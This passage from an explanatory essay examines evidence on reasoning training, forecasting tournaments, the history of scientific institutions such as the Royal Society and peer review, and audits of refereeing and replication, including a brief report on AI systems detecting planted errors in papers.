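A year of school therefore adds a modest amount compared with a standard deviation of 15 points, though a dozen years might add a lot if the gains accumulate. Ritchie and Tucker-Drob knew of no rigorous study that had tested whether they do. They also could not tell whether education improves general ability or only particular skills. *Is Education Associated With Improvements in General Cognitive Ability* studied a Scottish group tested at 11 and again at about 70, and found that a model in which education affects particular skills fitted better than one in which it affects general ability. This suggests that school teaches thinking skills more than it raises general intelligence.

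### Cognitive gadgets

Cecilia Heyes thinks culture supplies much more than the skills taught in school. In *Enquire within* (Heyes, 2018), she argues that cultural selection, which can improve practices without anyone understanding them, has shaped ways of thinking as well as tools. She calls these ways of thinking cognitive gadgets, in contrast to instincts. Reading is an uncontroversial example. Practised readers recognise words instantly and without effort, but writing is only about 5,000 years old, too recent for people to have evolved genes for reading. She also regards deliberate rules about whom to learn from as gadgets.

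*Rethinking Norm Psychology* extends the theory to norms. It proposes that people inherit general learning processes, which they share with other animals, but learn to think explicitly about rules through social interaction in childhood. If so, even the ability to take part in an institution is partly a learned thinking skill that adults have to pass on to each generation.

Nativists, who think that evolution gave people specialised mental abilities, reply that children around the world come to understand what other people think at roughly similar ages and with little deliberate teaching. Chimpanzees brought up in human homes don't acquire the same abilities. Heyes accepts that humans differ genetically from chimpanzees, for instance in their attention to other people and in how powerful their general learning and memory are, so the comparison with chimpanzees can't by itself show which side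 is right.

Bates's twin study found a strong genetic influence on reasoning, but the twins had all grown up in a society with schools. Comparing them can help explain why some reasoned better than others, but not how any of them would have reasoned without an education. Henrich and colleagues give the similar example of short-sightedness. Genes affect it in industrial countries, yet it hardly exists among hunter-gatherers, who don't spend their childhoods reading indoors.

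A better test comes from Nicaragua, where deaf children who came together in new schools from the 1970s created a sign language. Jennie Pyers and Ann Senghas reported in 2009 that the first generation of signers, by then adults, had few signs for mental states. They often failed to predict what someone with a false belief would do. Younger signers, who had grown up with a richer version of the language, did better. The older group improved over the next two years as they learned more signs for mental states. This fits Heyes's theory, but the study had only 18 participants, and a nativist can say that the new signs helped people use an ability they already had.

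### Teaching people to reason

Adults can learn new rules of reasoning quickly. In the 1980s, Richard Nisbett's group at the University of Michigan taught people the law of large numbers, the principle that large samples are more trustworthy than small ones (Fong, Krantz and Nisbett, 1986). The group used everyday problems, such as whether to choose a college based on a one-day visit or on the long experience of several friends. Untrained people used statistical reasoning in about 42% of their answers, compared with about 64% for people who had spent roughly half an hour on an explanation of the rule and some worked examples.

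The group then checked whether people would use what they had learned when nobody mentioned statistics. Interviewers telephoned students on a statistics course, pretending to conduct a survey about sport. One question was why baseball's rookie of the year usually does worse the next season. A good statistical answer is that an outstanding season normally involves some luck, which is unlikely to recur. About 16% of students gave this kind of answer at the start of the course and 37% at the end. The course more than doubled the rate, but most students still didn't apply what they had been taught.

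The effects of training also fade unevenly. Fong and Nisbett (1991) taught people the same rule with examples from either sport or ability testing. People applied it equally well to both topics immediately afterwards, but two weeks later they did better on the topic they had trained on, although they still beat untrained people on the other. Longer training has larger effects when it covers relevant material. Lehman, Lempert and Nisbett (1988) tested graduate students over two years and found that statistical reasoning about everyday problems improved by around 70% in psychology and 25% in medicine, but not in law or chemistry. The students had chosen their own fields, but comparing each group with its own earlier scores removes differences in starting ability.

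Later researchers tried to train people out of particular biases. Morewedge and colleagues (2015) had participants play a computer game or watch a video about errors such as looking only for evidence that supports one's hypothesis. The games reduced bias by at least 32% immediately and at least 24% two or three months later, and the videos reduced it by at least 19% at both times. However, the tests resembled the training, so the results didn't show whether people would behave differently at work. Sellier, Scopelliti and Morewedge (2019) addressed this by giving business students an unannounced case modelled on the decision to launch the space shuttle *Challenger*. Students scheduled to play the game before the case were less likely to choose the tempting but inferior solution than students scheduled to play it afterwards. Nobody's reputation or politics was at stake in that case, so it isn't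 strong evidence that training would remove the bias in the car experiment.

### The forecasting tournaments

The effects of training, teamwork and selecting talent are hard to compare when each study uses a different task. Forecasting tournaments sponsored by an American intelligence research agency between 2011 and 2015 measured all three on the same scale. Barbara Mellers, Philip Tetlock and their colleagues recruited thousands of volunteers to estimate the chances of events such as a leader losing office or a country leaving the eurozone. They scored each forecast by adding up the squared differences between the probability given to each outcome and the result, counted as 1 if the outcome happened and 0 if it didn't, so lower scores are better. A forecaster who gives 70% to an event that occurs scores (1 − 0.7)² + (0 − 0.3)² = 0.18. Always saying 50% scores 0.5.

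The researchers assigned people at random to receive training or not, and to work alone or in online teams that shared information and questioned one another's reasoning. The training took less than an hour and taught people, among other things, to start from how often similar events had happened and to average several estimates. According to Chang and colleagues (2016), it improved scores by 6% to 11% over the four years, and the benefit lasted through forecasting seasons of many months. Tetlock and Dan Gardner report in their book *Superforecasting* (2015) that teams were 23% more accurate than people working alone in the first year.

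After that year the researchers picked the top 2%, whom they called superforecasters, and put them into five teams of 12. According to Tetlock and Gardner, the superforecasters' accuracy then improved by about 50%. If their first-year results had been just luck, their accuracy should have fallen back towards the average.

These figures suggest that teamwork contributed more than a short course, and that talent combined with teamwork contributed most. They don't isolate the effect of talent, because the superforecasters all joined elite teams. Nobody knows how well they would have done alone, and the honour of being selected may have made them work harder. The training also lasted only an hour, compared with months in a team. The volunteers were already cleverer than the public, so ability probably mattered less among them than it would in a more typical group.

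Intelligence was only part of forecasting talent. Mellers and colleagues (2015) found that scores on a test of abstract reasoning correlated with accuracy at a little over 0.2. At that level, the more intelligent of two forecasters would be the more accurate about 57% of the time. How often people updated their forecasts predicted accuracy much better, with a correlation of nearly 0.5, though this partly reflects effort and fresher news. Intelligence is also linked to accuracy outside tournaments. *IQ, genes, and miscalibrated expectations* (2025) studied errors in people's expectations about their own lives, and Neuroscience News' *Smarter Minds Predict Better* reports that people with high IQs made smaller errors and less erratic predictions.

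Satopää, Salikhov, Tetlock and Mellers (2021) later asked why the tournament's three methods worked. Their model attributes forecasting error to bias, too little information, and noise. Bias is a consistent tendency to give probabilities that are too high or too low. Information is the variation in forecasts that tracks what will happen. Noise is variation unrelated to the outcome, as when a forecaster overreacts to an irrelevant headline. The model estimates all three by comparing the average forecast with how often events occurred and measuring how much of the variation in forecasts tracks the outcomes.

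Training, teaming and selection all worked largely by reducing noise. As a rough rule, about half of the improvement came from less noise, and about a quarter each from less bias and more information. The result for training is surprising because the researchers had designed it to combat biases. The exact shares are less certain than the improvements themselves because they depend on the model's assumptions about how people form probabilities.

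An organisation can remove some noise without improving anybody's judgement. Averaging ten forecasts cuts the variance of their noise by 90% if that noise is independent, but doesn't reduce a bias the forecasters share. The method of combining forecasts also matters. Atanasov and colleagues (2017) randomly assigned more than 2,400 of the tournament's forecasters to bet in a prediction market or to state probabilities, alone or in teams. Market prices were more accurate than a simple average of the stated probabilities. But the teams' combined forecasts were more accurate than the market when the researchers gave more weight to recent forecasts and to people with good records, and corrected the average for excessive caution.

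## The historical record of scientific institutions

The forecasting tournaments lasted only four years, but the historical record allows a longer comparison. Europeans' innate ability can hardly have changed between 1600 and 1750, while their ways of studying nature changed greatly. New rules may explain part of that change, but people's skills, instruments and incomes also changed, so the comparison holds only innate ability constant.

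The French occupation of parts of Germany after the Revolution of 1789 comes a little closer to an experiment. The French introduced equality before the law and abolished the guilds. *Do institutions evolve like material technologies?* (Molho, Peña and colleagues, 2024) reports that the regions that spent longer under these institutions are more technologically innovative to this day. The occupation didn't raise anyone's innate ability, so the rules are a more likely cause. However, the French did not choose the regions at random, and innovation isn't the same as reliability.

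### Boyle's witnesses

The Royal Society of London, founded in 1660, was one of the first lasting scientific societies. Its showpiece was an air pump that Robert Hooke and an instrument maker had built for Robert Boyle, a rich experimenter. The operator drew air out of a glass globe of about 30 quarts by working a piston and two valves by hand until the piston became too hard to move. Air kept leaking back in, and Boyle tried to seal the leaks with pitch, salad oil and a paste of quicklime and cheese.

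Boyle wanted people to accept the results of his air-pump experiments as fact, although few of them would ever see one. Shapin (1984), in *Pump and Circumstance*, describes how he tried to persuade them. The Royal Society ran the pump in its public rooms, whereas alchemists worked in private. Hooke drew up a procedure under which several of the people present would sign a register of what they had seen. For an important trial, Boyle named his witnesses, who included Christopher Wren. He compared them to witnesses in a murder trial, where two, but not one, were enough to convict. For everyone else he wrote long, detailed reports, often as letters, so that readers could repeat the experiment or at least picture it. Shapin calls picturing an experiment in this way "virtual witnessing".

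Witnesses' signatures protect well against a single liar but much less against a faulty pump, because 60 people watching the same leak will make the same mistake. Checking the pump took a second pump, and pumps were expensive and hard to work, so it was a long time before the Society's members could do much of the replication they believed in. Shapin can trace at most seven pumps in the decade after the invention. Boyle complained that in five or six years he had heard of only one or two that other people had got working.

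Shapin and Schaffer (1985), in "Seeing and Believing", argue that a "matter of fact" was a social product as well as a finding about nature. The philosopher Thomas Hobbes rejected Robert Boyle's whole experimental approach, saying that the glass globe of Boyle's air pump was always full and that experiments could never give the certainty philosophy required. To side with Boyle, people had to accept conventions about whom to believe and how to disagree. Some of these conventions had little to do with evidence, such as treating an Oxford professor as a better witness than an Oxfordshire peasant.

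This explains how Boyle's circle came to agree, but it doesn't show whether they were right. Later experimenters with better pumps confirmed much of what Boyle had reported about air pressure, which social convention alone can't explain.

### Journals and priority

Discoverers who share a finding early risk losing the credit for it. In 1676 Hooke guarded against this by publishing his law of springs as a jumble of letters, which he unscrambled two years later. The anagram proved that he had the law first, but nobody could test the law in the meantime.

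The Royal Society recorded who had told it what, and when, so people could reveal a discovery and keep the credit. Its secretary, Henry Oldenburg, described this practice to Boyle in letters of 1664. Moxham and Fyfe (2017), in *The Royal Society and the Prehistory of Peer Review, 1665-1965*, point out that the letters were about the Society's manuscript records, although some historians have read them as a plan for the first scientific journal, the *Philosophical Transactions*. Oldenburg launched the journal in 1665 as a private business. He looked for material, translated it, printed what he found interesting and only occasionally asked anyone else's opinion, so most criticism came from readers after publication.

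### Merton's norms and Strevens's rule

In 1942, the sociologist Robert Merton tried to state the norms that scientists share. Universalism requires them to judge a claim regardless of who made it. Communism, in Merton's sense, means findings belong to everybody and the discoverer keeps only the recognition. Disinterestedness rules out bending results for private gain, and organised scepticism means the community examines every claim before accepting it.

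Merton thought scientists behaved well because rivals could check their work, not because they were unusually virtuous. But his norms describe real scientists only loosely. Ian Mitroff interviewed 42 scientists who studied the Apollo moon rocks and reported in 1974 that many valued stubborn commitment to one's own theory, and sometimes secrecy. Lovén (2026), in *AI-augmented science and the new institutional scarcities*, accordingly treats organised scepticism as an ideal that scientists profess and that earns trust only when somebody does the checking.

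In *The Knowledge Machine* (2020), Michael Strevens attributes most of the success of science to one rule, which he calls the iron rule. Scientists must settle their public disputes by empirical tests for which rival theories predict different results, and may not appeal to scripture, philosophy or beauty. They can think whatever they like in private. Strevens considers the rule partly irrational, because it makes people ignore arguments that might be relevant, but he thinks it also motivates them. People who can win an argument only with data will spend years on tedious measurements they would not otherwise make, and small discrepancies in those measurements can decide between theories. He thinks science arrived so late in history because hardly anyone would have thought of such an odd restriction.

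The rule doesn't require scientists to interpret evidence impartially. In 1919 Arthur Eddington and his colleagues photographed an eclipse to find out whether the Sun bends starlight by 1.75 arcseconds, as Einstein predicted, or by about half that, as Newton's theory implied. One telescope gave 0.93, close to the Newtonian value. The astronomers discounted it because its images were poor and relied on two others, which gave 1.61 and 1.98. Some critics have suspected Eddington of favouring Einstein. In Strevens's account such bias does limited harm, because Eddington had to base his argument on photographs and later astronomers could take better ones.

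It is hard to show that scientists followed the rule when it is supposed to have made the difference. Strevens's model scientist is Isaac Newton, who in 1713 added a note to his *Principia* declining to guess at the cause of gravity. But in the same note Newton discusses God at length and says that the subject belongs to natural philosophy.

### Newton's physics and alchemy

Newton may offer a test of how much rules matter, because the same man worked on physics and alchemy over the same decades. Other people could criticise and test his physics. After he published his theory of colours in the *Philosophical Transactions* in 1672, Hooke attacked it, and others tried the prism experiments themselves. The *Principia* of 1687 contained calculations that astronomers could compare with the motions of the Moon, planets and comets.

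Newton's physics transformed astronomy, but his alchemy, which he kept mostly to himself, never produced any gold. He left about a million words on alchemy, many of them copied from authors who hid their recipes behind names like "green lion". In 1676 Boyle described in the *Transactions* a kind of mercury that grew hot when mixed with gold, and asked whether he should reveal how he made it. Newton wrote to the journal's editor, Oldenburg, that he hoped Boyle would keep silent.

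Historians of alchemy, among them William Newman and Lawrence Principe, object to this contrast. Many alchemists weighed their materials and tested their products. Newton's laboratory notebooks record careful experiments, and Boyle, who championed public experiment, also hoped to make gold. Newman argues that alchemy helped Newton's work in optics, where Newton split white light and recombined it much as Boyle had done with saltpetre.

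Newton did not welcome criticism of his physics either. The quarrels over colour made him reluctant to publish, and he held back his *Opticks* until 1704, the year after Hooke died. Edmond Halley had to persuade him to publish the *Principia*, and then had to pay for the printing himself.

The biggest difficulty with using Newton as an example is that his two subjects differed in how promising they were as well as in their rules. Nobody can turn lead into gold in a furnace, so no rule could have made his alchemy succeed, although open criticism might have persuaded him to give up sooner.

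### Einstein, Rosen and the referee

In 1936, Albert Einstein and his assistant Nathan Rosen sent the American journal *Physical Review* a paper arguing that gravitational waves do not exist. Einstein had predicted these ripples in space and time 20 years earlier, and physicists first detected them in 2015. After more than a month, the journal's editor, John Tate, sent the paper to the cosmologist Howard Percy Robertson for review. Eleven days later, Robertson returned it with ten pages of comments that identified a mistake and explained how to fix it.

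*Einstein Versus the Physical Review* (Kennefick, 2005) reconstructs what followed. Einstein replied that he had not authorised Tate to show the paper to specialists, dismissed the comments as erroneous and withdrew the paper. Another journal accepted it with the mistake uncorrected. That autumn Robertson befriended Einstein's new assistant, Leopold Infeld, went through the argument with him and found an error. When Infeld told him, Einstein said he had found an error himself the night before. He rewrote the paper in proof with Robertson's help. The revised version described a type of gravitational wave.

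The original manuscript is lost, but Blum (2022), in *Einstein's second-biggest blunder*, works out the probable mistake from Robertson's report. Einstein and Rosen had introduced a new coordinate, calculated from the quantities that describe the geometry of space and time. They also assumed ordinary straight-line coordinates, in which those quantities are the same everywhere in empty, flat space. The new coordinate would therefore have the same value at every point and could not distinguish one point from another. Robertson's remedy was to use cylindrical coordinates. In flat space the new coordinate then measures distance from a central axis, and the equations describe waves around that axis. Blum thinks it quite plausible that Einstein noticed the mistake on his own.

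The referee found the mistake quickly, but the rule could not make Einstein listen, and he was free to go to another journal. Either a conversation between colleagues or his own second thoughts changed his mind. Still, Robertson might never have studied the argument so closely if Tate hadn't asked him to. The rule also depended on the referee's ability, and few people in America knew the subject well enough to write such a report. Rosen had meanwhile moved to the Soviet Union, where in 1937 he published a separate argument that one kind of gravitational wave could not exist. Bondi, Pirani and Robinson explained the error in 1959.

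People remember this case because the author was famous and the mistake was dramatic, so we can't infer from it how often referees catch errors. Tate had apparently published two earlier papers by Einstein and Rosen without consulting a referee. One of them, written with Boris Podolsky, became a classic of quantum physics.

### N-rays

In the N-ray affair, a mistake spread through many laboratories. René Blondlot, a respected physicist in Nancy, announced in 1903 that he had discovered a new kind of radiation, which he called N-rays. To detect it, an observer sat in a dark room and judged whether a faint spark or glowing screen had become slightly brighter. Over the next few years, more than 100 scientists published some 300 papers on N-rays. Dozens of people reported seeing the effect, but many physicists in other countries tried and saw nothing.

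The American physicist Robert Wood visited Blondlot's laboratory in 1904. Blondlot was using an aluminium prism to spread N-rays into a spectrum and reading the positions of its lines. Wood secretly removed the prism in the dark, and by his account the readings stayed the same. In another test he replaced a steel file, which supposedly gave off N-rays, with a piece of wood, and the observer still reported the effect. He described the visit in *Nature*, and interest soon collapsed outside France.

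The observers were mostly competent scientists, but they knew when they were supposed to see a brighter light, so their agreement was weak evidence, like that of the firearms checkers who already knew the original verdict. Wood's trick removed that knowledge for a few minutes. A French magazine later proposed an open test of the same kind, using sealed boxes that might or might not contain a source of N-rays, but Blondlot declined.

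The sociologist Malcolm Ashmore has objected that everybody took Wood's word for what happened in the dark. Wood had come as a sceptic and had no independent witness to the trick, so his test would not have met Boyle's standards. The test also came after many failed replications, which might have ended belief in N-rays without him, though more slowly.

### Science without referees

Neither Blondlot's papers nor Wood's exposure of them had to pass outside referees. This is the strongest evidence against giving refereeing much credit for the rise of science. According to Baldwin (2020), in *Peer Review*, the popular story that Oldenburg invented peer review in 1665 comes from a 1971 paper by Merton and Harriet Zuckerman, who had misunderstood or misdated some of Oldenburg's letters.

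The Royal Society took over the *Transactions* in 1752, after the satirist John Hill had mocked its weaker papers. A committee then voted on each paper by secret ballot, without discussion. This protected the independence of the votes, which the jury theorem requires, but members usually judged a paper from its abstract alone. They mostly screened out unsuitable papers, and around 1800 about 65% of the papers read to the Society were later printed. From 1752 until 1957 the journal carried a notice that the Society took no responsibility for the facts or reasoning in its papers.

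In the late eighteenth century, committees of the academy in Paris tried to replicate the findings that outsiders submitted. According to *Peer review* (Fyfe, 2015), the academy had abandoned this practice by the 1830s because it took too long.

In 1831 William Whewell suggested that the Royal Society publish signed reports on the papers it received. Baldwin, drawing on the historian Alex Csiszar, describes how Whewell and his fellow referee disagreed so strongly about the first paper that they struggled to write a report both would sign. The Society soon made the reports confidential and used them to decide what to print. Referees also had to consider money, and from 1907 the Society told them what each paper would cost to publish. Moxham and Fyfe conclude that the Society's referees and committees considered the reliability of research only intermittently.

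Many leading journals did not routinely use referees when physicists developed relativity and quantum mechanics and biologists discovered the structure of DNA. The French academy's *Comptes rendus*, where Blondlot published, had decided against referees in 1835 in order to publish faster. The *Annalen der Physik*, which published Einstein's 1905 papers, relied on its editors, who rejected no more than 5% to 10% of submissions. *In referees we trust?* (Baldwin, 2017) reports that the *Physical Review* began to referee every paper only in the 1960s. *Nature* and *The Lancet* did not routinely use referees until the 1970s, according to *Biomedical publishing*.

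Science can succeed without routine refereeing, but these journals had other checks. Max Planck, one of the best physicists of his time, helped to edit the *Annalen*. The Royal Society heard a paper only if a fellow vouched for it, and readers could attack bad work in print, as Wood did. *Peer review as conflict*, a reader's letter in *Physics Today*, objects that peer review evolved over centuries and that historians should look beyond Britain before they name Whewell as its inventor. If informal review counts as peer review, the late date of routine refereeing matters less.

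Baldwin says that before the Cold War people did not regard journals without referees as less reliable than refereed ones. But nobody seems to have measured what share of the findings in either kind of journal was true.

Referees could also block good ideas. In 1845, John James Waterston sent the Royal Society a paper on the molecular theory of gases, about 10 to 15 years before better-known work by Clausius and Maxwell. According to Gibson's *Perils of Peer Review*, the referee called it "nothing but nonsense" and it was then forgotten for 45 years. Strictly speaking, this hindered discovery but did not make science less reliable.

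Refereeing spread after the Second World War partly because editors had more papers than they could read. Its prestige came largely from politics. In the 1970s, several members of the United States Congress attacked National Science Foundation grants as a waste of money, and two demanded far more control over the foundation's spending. At hearings in 1975, scientists and officials defended peer review as indispensable, which helped the foundation keep scientists in charge of grant decisions. They may have been right about its value, but journals and funders had adopted peer review without testing how many errors referees catch. Researchers have since tried to measure this.

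### Printing, instruments, mathematics and wealth

Much of the new science came before the scientific societies. Copernicus put the Sun at the centre of the planets in 1543, Galileo reported the moons of Jupiter in 1610, and William Harvey described the circulation of the blood in 1628.

Johannes Kepler's work on Mars shows what people could do without such societies. Kepler had the measurements of Tycho Brahe, who had built large and very accurate instruments with money from the Danish king. The best circular orbit he could find missed some of Tycho's positions by eight arcminutes, about a quarter of the width of the full Moon. Most earlier astronomers would have ignored such a small error. Kepler trusted the measurements, gave up the circle and found that Mars moves in an ellipse, which he published in 1609. He did what Strevens's rule requires out of personal habit, without a scientific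 society to enforce it. His discovery also required wealth, instruments and mathematics.

Printing is another candidate. It gave distant readers identical copies of a table or diagram to compare with their own observations, and Boyle's detailed reports would have reached few people without it. But printing can't be sufficient, since China had it for centuries before Europe. Its effects also depended on who controlled it. Molho and colleagues mention that the Ottoman authorities limited its spread because they feared losing power.

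Each of these explanations overlaps with the institutional one. Boyle could afford a pump because he was the son of an earl, and Shapin notes that sharing the cost of such instruments was one of the main reasons people gave for founding scientific societies. A society might therefore have helped science as much by buying equipment as by enforcing norms. The same problem arises in the twentieth century. American federal spending on research had grown 25-fold by 1953, just as refereeing was spreading, so the successes of postwar science can't simply be attributed to refereeing.

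The historical evidence makes it unlikely that any one rule was responsible. It supports the narrower claim that public criticism and outside tests, such as Robertson's and Wood's, can correct mistakes that able people miss. Even for this claim, the evidence comes from well-known cases, and nobody has a list of the errors that were never corrected.

### Do good institutions survive?

Tools tend to improve over time because people keep the better ones. Molho and colleagues argue that this kind of selection works less well on norms and institutions. If so, the long survival of scientific institutions may be weaker evidence that they work than the survival of a tool is. But Molho and colleagues are writing about rules for cooperation in general, so applying their argument to science is an extrapolation.

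Part of the problem is a lack of variety. One person can try a new wheel setting, but a whole group has to adopt a new rule, and people often have to look at other groups to see an alternative. Rules are also harder to judge than wheels, which can be timed. The effects of a rule may take years to appear, and people with different interests will disagree about whether they are good.

The value of following a rule also depends on how many others follow it. A journal that gave up refereeing today might lose its authors even if its papers remained as reliable, because universities expect refereed publications. Penalties for breaking with custom can make change even harder. Molho and colleagues describe a large experiment in which participants could set such penalties. The participants tended to set them too high, which prevented changes that would have benefited the participants.

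Selection among institutions sometimes works. In other experiments, people could choose between a group that punished free riders and one that didn't. Most eventually moved to the group with punishment, where everyone earned more. However, they could see the earnings, while scientists choosing a journal can't see what share of its findings is true.

Science also has more varied institutions than a single state or village. For more than a century, journals with referees competed with journals without them, so scientists could compare the two. But authors mostly chose a journal for its speed, prestige or readership, and a journal can have all three while publishing many false findings.

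## Trials and audits of peer review, replication and preregistration

Researchers have tried to measure how well reviewers check papers by planting errors in manuscripts and by having two committees judge the same papers. They have also repeated hundreds of published studies to see how often the findings hold up. The results give a rough idea of what refereeing, replication and preregistration each add, though only some of the evidence comes from randomised trials.

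### How many errors referees find

Fiona Godlee and her colleagues published one of the first large trials of peer review in 1998. They took a paper that the *British Medical Journal* (*BMJ*) had already accepted, introduced eight weaknesses and sent it to 420 referees. The 221 who replied commented on an average of two. They randomly chose some referees to review the paper without knowing who had written it, and some to sign their reports, but neither rule changed how many weaknesses the referees found.

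Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008), in *What errors do peer reviewers detect*, analysed a trial of 607 *BMJ* referees. Each referee received three papers, each containing nine planted major errors. The referees found an average of 2.58 errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third.

Journals usually ask more than one referee to review a paper. If each finds 29% of the major errors and their misses are independent, three referees will find 1 − 0.71³ = 64%. But some errors are harder to see than others. If half of the errors are undetectable to every referee and each referee independently finds 58% of the rest, each still finds 29% overall, but three together find only 46%.

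These counts may understate how well refereeing keeps bad papers out, because one serious flaw is enough reason to reject a paper. A referee from one of the *BMJ*'s tests wrote to Times Higher Education that they had listed three fatal flaws and offered to look for more. In a similar trial at an emergency medicine journal, Baxt and colleagues (1998) planted ten major errors in an invented manuscript. About 59% of the referees recommended rejection, though they had found only 39% of the major errors on average. More worryingly, 68% of all the referees failed to notice that the results didn't support the conclusions.

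Referees also seem to check some results more closely than others. EASE's *Positive-outcome bias in peer review* (2010) describes a trial in which 210 referees at two orthopaedic journals received one of two versions of a paper. Both versions had the same methods, but only one reported a difference between treatments. Referees were more likely to recommend the version that reported a difference, found fewer errors in it and gave its methods a higher score.

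Short courses have done little to make people better referees. Cochrane's *What are the benefits of training peer reviewers?* covers ten randomised trials, only one of which measured how many errors people found. In that trial, trained referees found 3.25 of nine errors and untrained ones found 2.7. According to ASAPbio, a group that promotes open review, the benefit was no longer apparent six months later. Ability could still matter, since a short course is no substitute for years of experience with a method. A checklist may do more for some tasks. Chauvin and colleagues (2019) found that early-career researchers who used one were better than journals' usual reviewers at noticing when a clinical trial report left out important information.

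AI models now score much higher than these referees on tests of this kind, though the comparison is loose because the papers and errors were different. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave them to 11 AI systems. The best found 71 and the worst 30. Repeated runs of the same model found no more errors, but pooling all the systems' reports raised the total to 93, so the models missed partly different errors. The seven errors that every system missed were all omissions, such as a deleted statement about preregistration. The best system made 512 comments on the ten papers, and nobody checked how many were right. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) reports that the strongest systems found 57% to 73% of the subtlest errors planted in astrophysics and machine learning papers, while two openly available models tuned for reviewing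 found almost none of the planted errors.

Tests with planted errors can't show how much refereeing improves real papers, so researchers have compared preprints, which authors post before review, with the versions journals later published. *Comparing quality of reporting between preprints and peer-reviewed articles* found that the journal versions reported about 5 percentage points more of the information readers need. *Comparison of Preprint Postings of Randomized Clinical Trials on COVID-19* examined 119 trials. The two versions differed substantially in 65, for instance in their analyses or secondary outcomes, but the conclusions changed in only two trials. Studies that define a change more loosely find higher rates. *Comparison of effect estimates between preprints and peer-reviewed journal articles* cites a study that found differences in the conclusions of 17.2% of COVID-19 abstracts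 and 7.2% of other abstracts.

Those comparisons leave out papers that no journal published, so they don't measure whatever refereeing achieves by keeping papers out. The 2007 Cochrane review *Editorial peer review for improving the quality of reports of biomedical studies* found little evidence that peer review ensures the quality of research, but warned that the lack of good studies doesn't show that it fails. Only one small study had tested the validity of peer review.

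### Two committees for the same papers

NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, has twice tested how much its decisions depend on who reviews a paper. Cortes and Lawrence, who organised the 2014 conference, ran the first experiment that year and describe it in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021). Two separate committees judged the same 166 papers and disagreed about whether to accept 43 of them (26%).

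*Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) reports a larger version from 2021, in which the committees disagreed on 203 of 882 papers (23%). Two committees that each accepted 22.7% of papers at random would disagree on 35% (2 × 0.227 × 0.773), so the real committees did better than chance, but not by much. About half of the papers that one committee accepted were rejected by the other. Of the papers that one committee chose for special presentation, the other would have chosen only about one in nine.

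Much of this disagreement comes from differences in taste. Cortes and Lawrence estimated that, after correcting for how generously each referee marks, about half of the variation in scores reflected quality that referees agreed on and half reflected the individual referee's opinion. Opinions about novelty or importance can differ without anyone being wrong. In 2021 the organisers accepted any paper that either committee recommended, unless it had a fatal flaw. They rejected four papers for fatal flaws, and in two more cases the committees disagreed about whether a flaw was fatal. Very few of the 203 split decisions therefore seem to have depended on whether a paper was basically sound.

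Cortes and Lawrence compared the referees' scores with later citations because, they note, the committees could have been wrong even if they had agreed. They detected no correlation among accepted papers but did detect one among rejected papers, which suggests that the referees were better at recognising weak papers than at picking out the best. Citations measure influence, though, and false findings can also be influential.

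### Repeating published studies

Replication tests findings that referees have seen only as written reports. In *Estimating the reproducibility of psychological science*, the Open Science Collaboration (2015) repeated 100 studies published in three leading psychology journals in 2008. The 270 contributors used the original materials where they could and asked the original authors to comment on their plans. Statistically significant results (those that would arise less than 5% of the time if there were no effect) were reported in 97% of the original studies but only 36% of the replications. The average effect in the replications was half as large. Results held up in 50% of the cognitive psychology studies but only 25% of the social psychology studies.

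The strength of the original evidence predicted replication success better than characteristics of the research teams, such as experience. This is some evidence that how people did the research mattered more than who did it. But nearly everyone involved was a trained researcher, so differences in ability may have been too small to detect.

The 36% is one of several success rates the collaboration reported. The replication teams judged that 39% of the findings replicated. In 47% of cases, the original effect lay within the replication's 95% confidence interval, the range of effects reasonably compatible with the new data. When the researchers combined the old and new data, 68% of the effects were significant.

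These criteria can disagree. Suppose an original study reports a significant effect of 0.40, with a standard error of 0.15. The table applies three criteria to three hypothetical replications.

| Replication's estimate (standard error) | Significant on its own? | Original effect within its interval? | Significant when combined with the original? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 (0.05) | Yes | No, the interval is 0.10 to 0.30 | Yes |
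| 0.15 (0.14) | No | Yes, the interval is −0.12 to 0.42 | Yes |
| 0.05 (0.05) | No | No, the interval is −0.05 to 0.15 | No |

The first replication shows that there is an effect but that the original study exaggerated it. The second is consistent with the original largely because it is too imprecise to rule out much. Lee (2026), in *Critically Engaged Pragmatism*, stresses that such criteria suit different purposes. Someone deciding how much confidence to place in a claim should usually consider all the evidence, and a replication that is not statistically significant may still add to the case for the claim. But combining the data assumes that the original result is unbiased. If journals mostly publish studies that happened to find large effects, the combined estimate will be too high as well.

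Later projects in the social sciences had somewhat higher success rates. Teams led by Colin Camerer successfully replicated 11 of 18 economics experiments and 13 of 21 social science experiments from *Nature* and *Science*. Many Labs 2, which ran each study in dozens of laboratories, confirmed 15 of 28 findings.

Researchers whose findings failed to replicate often replied that the replicators had made mistakes or missed an important detail. Charles Ebersole and colleagues tested this explanation in 2020. They took ten studies from the 2015 project whose replications had drawn such criticism, had experts review and improve the replication plans, and ran the old and new versions side by side. The expert advice made almost no difference for these ten studies. The median correlation was 0.04 with the old plans and 0.05 with the new ones, compared with 0.37 in the original studies.

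### The SCORE programme

The largest audit so far is SCORE, a programme funded by the American military research agency DARPA. Its 865 researchers sampled claims from 3,900 social and behavioural science papers published between 2009 and 2018, and the main results came out in April 2026.

Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences*, tried to replicate findings from 164 of these papers. By the usual criterion of a significant result in the same direction as the original, 49% succeeded. Success rates for the six disciplines ranged from 42.5% to 63%, but the differences between them could easily be due to chance. The median effect, measured as a correlation, fell from 0.25 in the original studies to 0.10 in the replications.

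Tyner and colleagues applied 12 other criteria, and the success rate ranged from 28.6% to 74.8%. The lowest rate comes from asking whether the original effect lies within the replication's confidence interval. Large replications can fail this criterion even when the original effect was only moderately exaggerated, because their confidence intervals are narrow. The highest rate comes from combining the original and new data, which counts the original success as part of the evidence.

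The usual criterion can also mislead, because some failed replications may have missed real effects that were much weaker than originally reported. The median replication had a 99.6% chance of detecting an effect as large as the original study had reported, which makes a failure look like strong evidence against the claim. But a study with the same sample size has only about a 45% chance of detecting an effect 40% as large, which is roughly the size of the typical replicated effect.

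The 49% is therefore not a measure of how reliable the published findings are. A successful replication can also be wrong, because it may repeat a flaw in the original design. The sample also favoured studies that somebody was willing and able to repeat.

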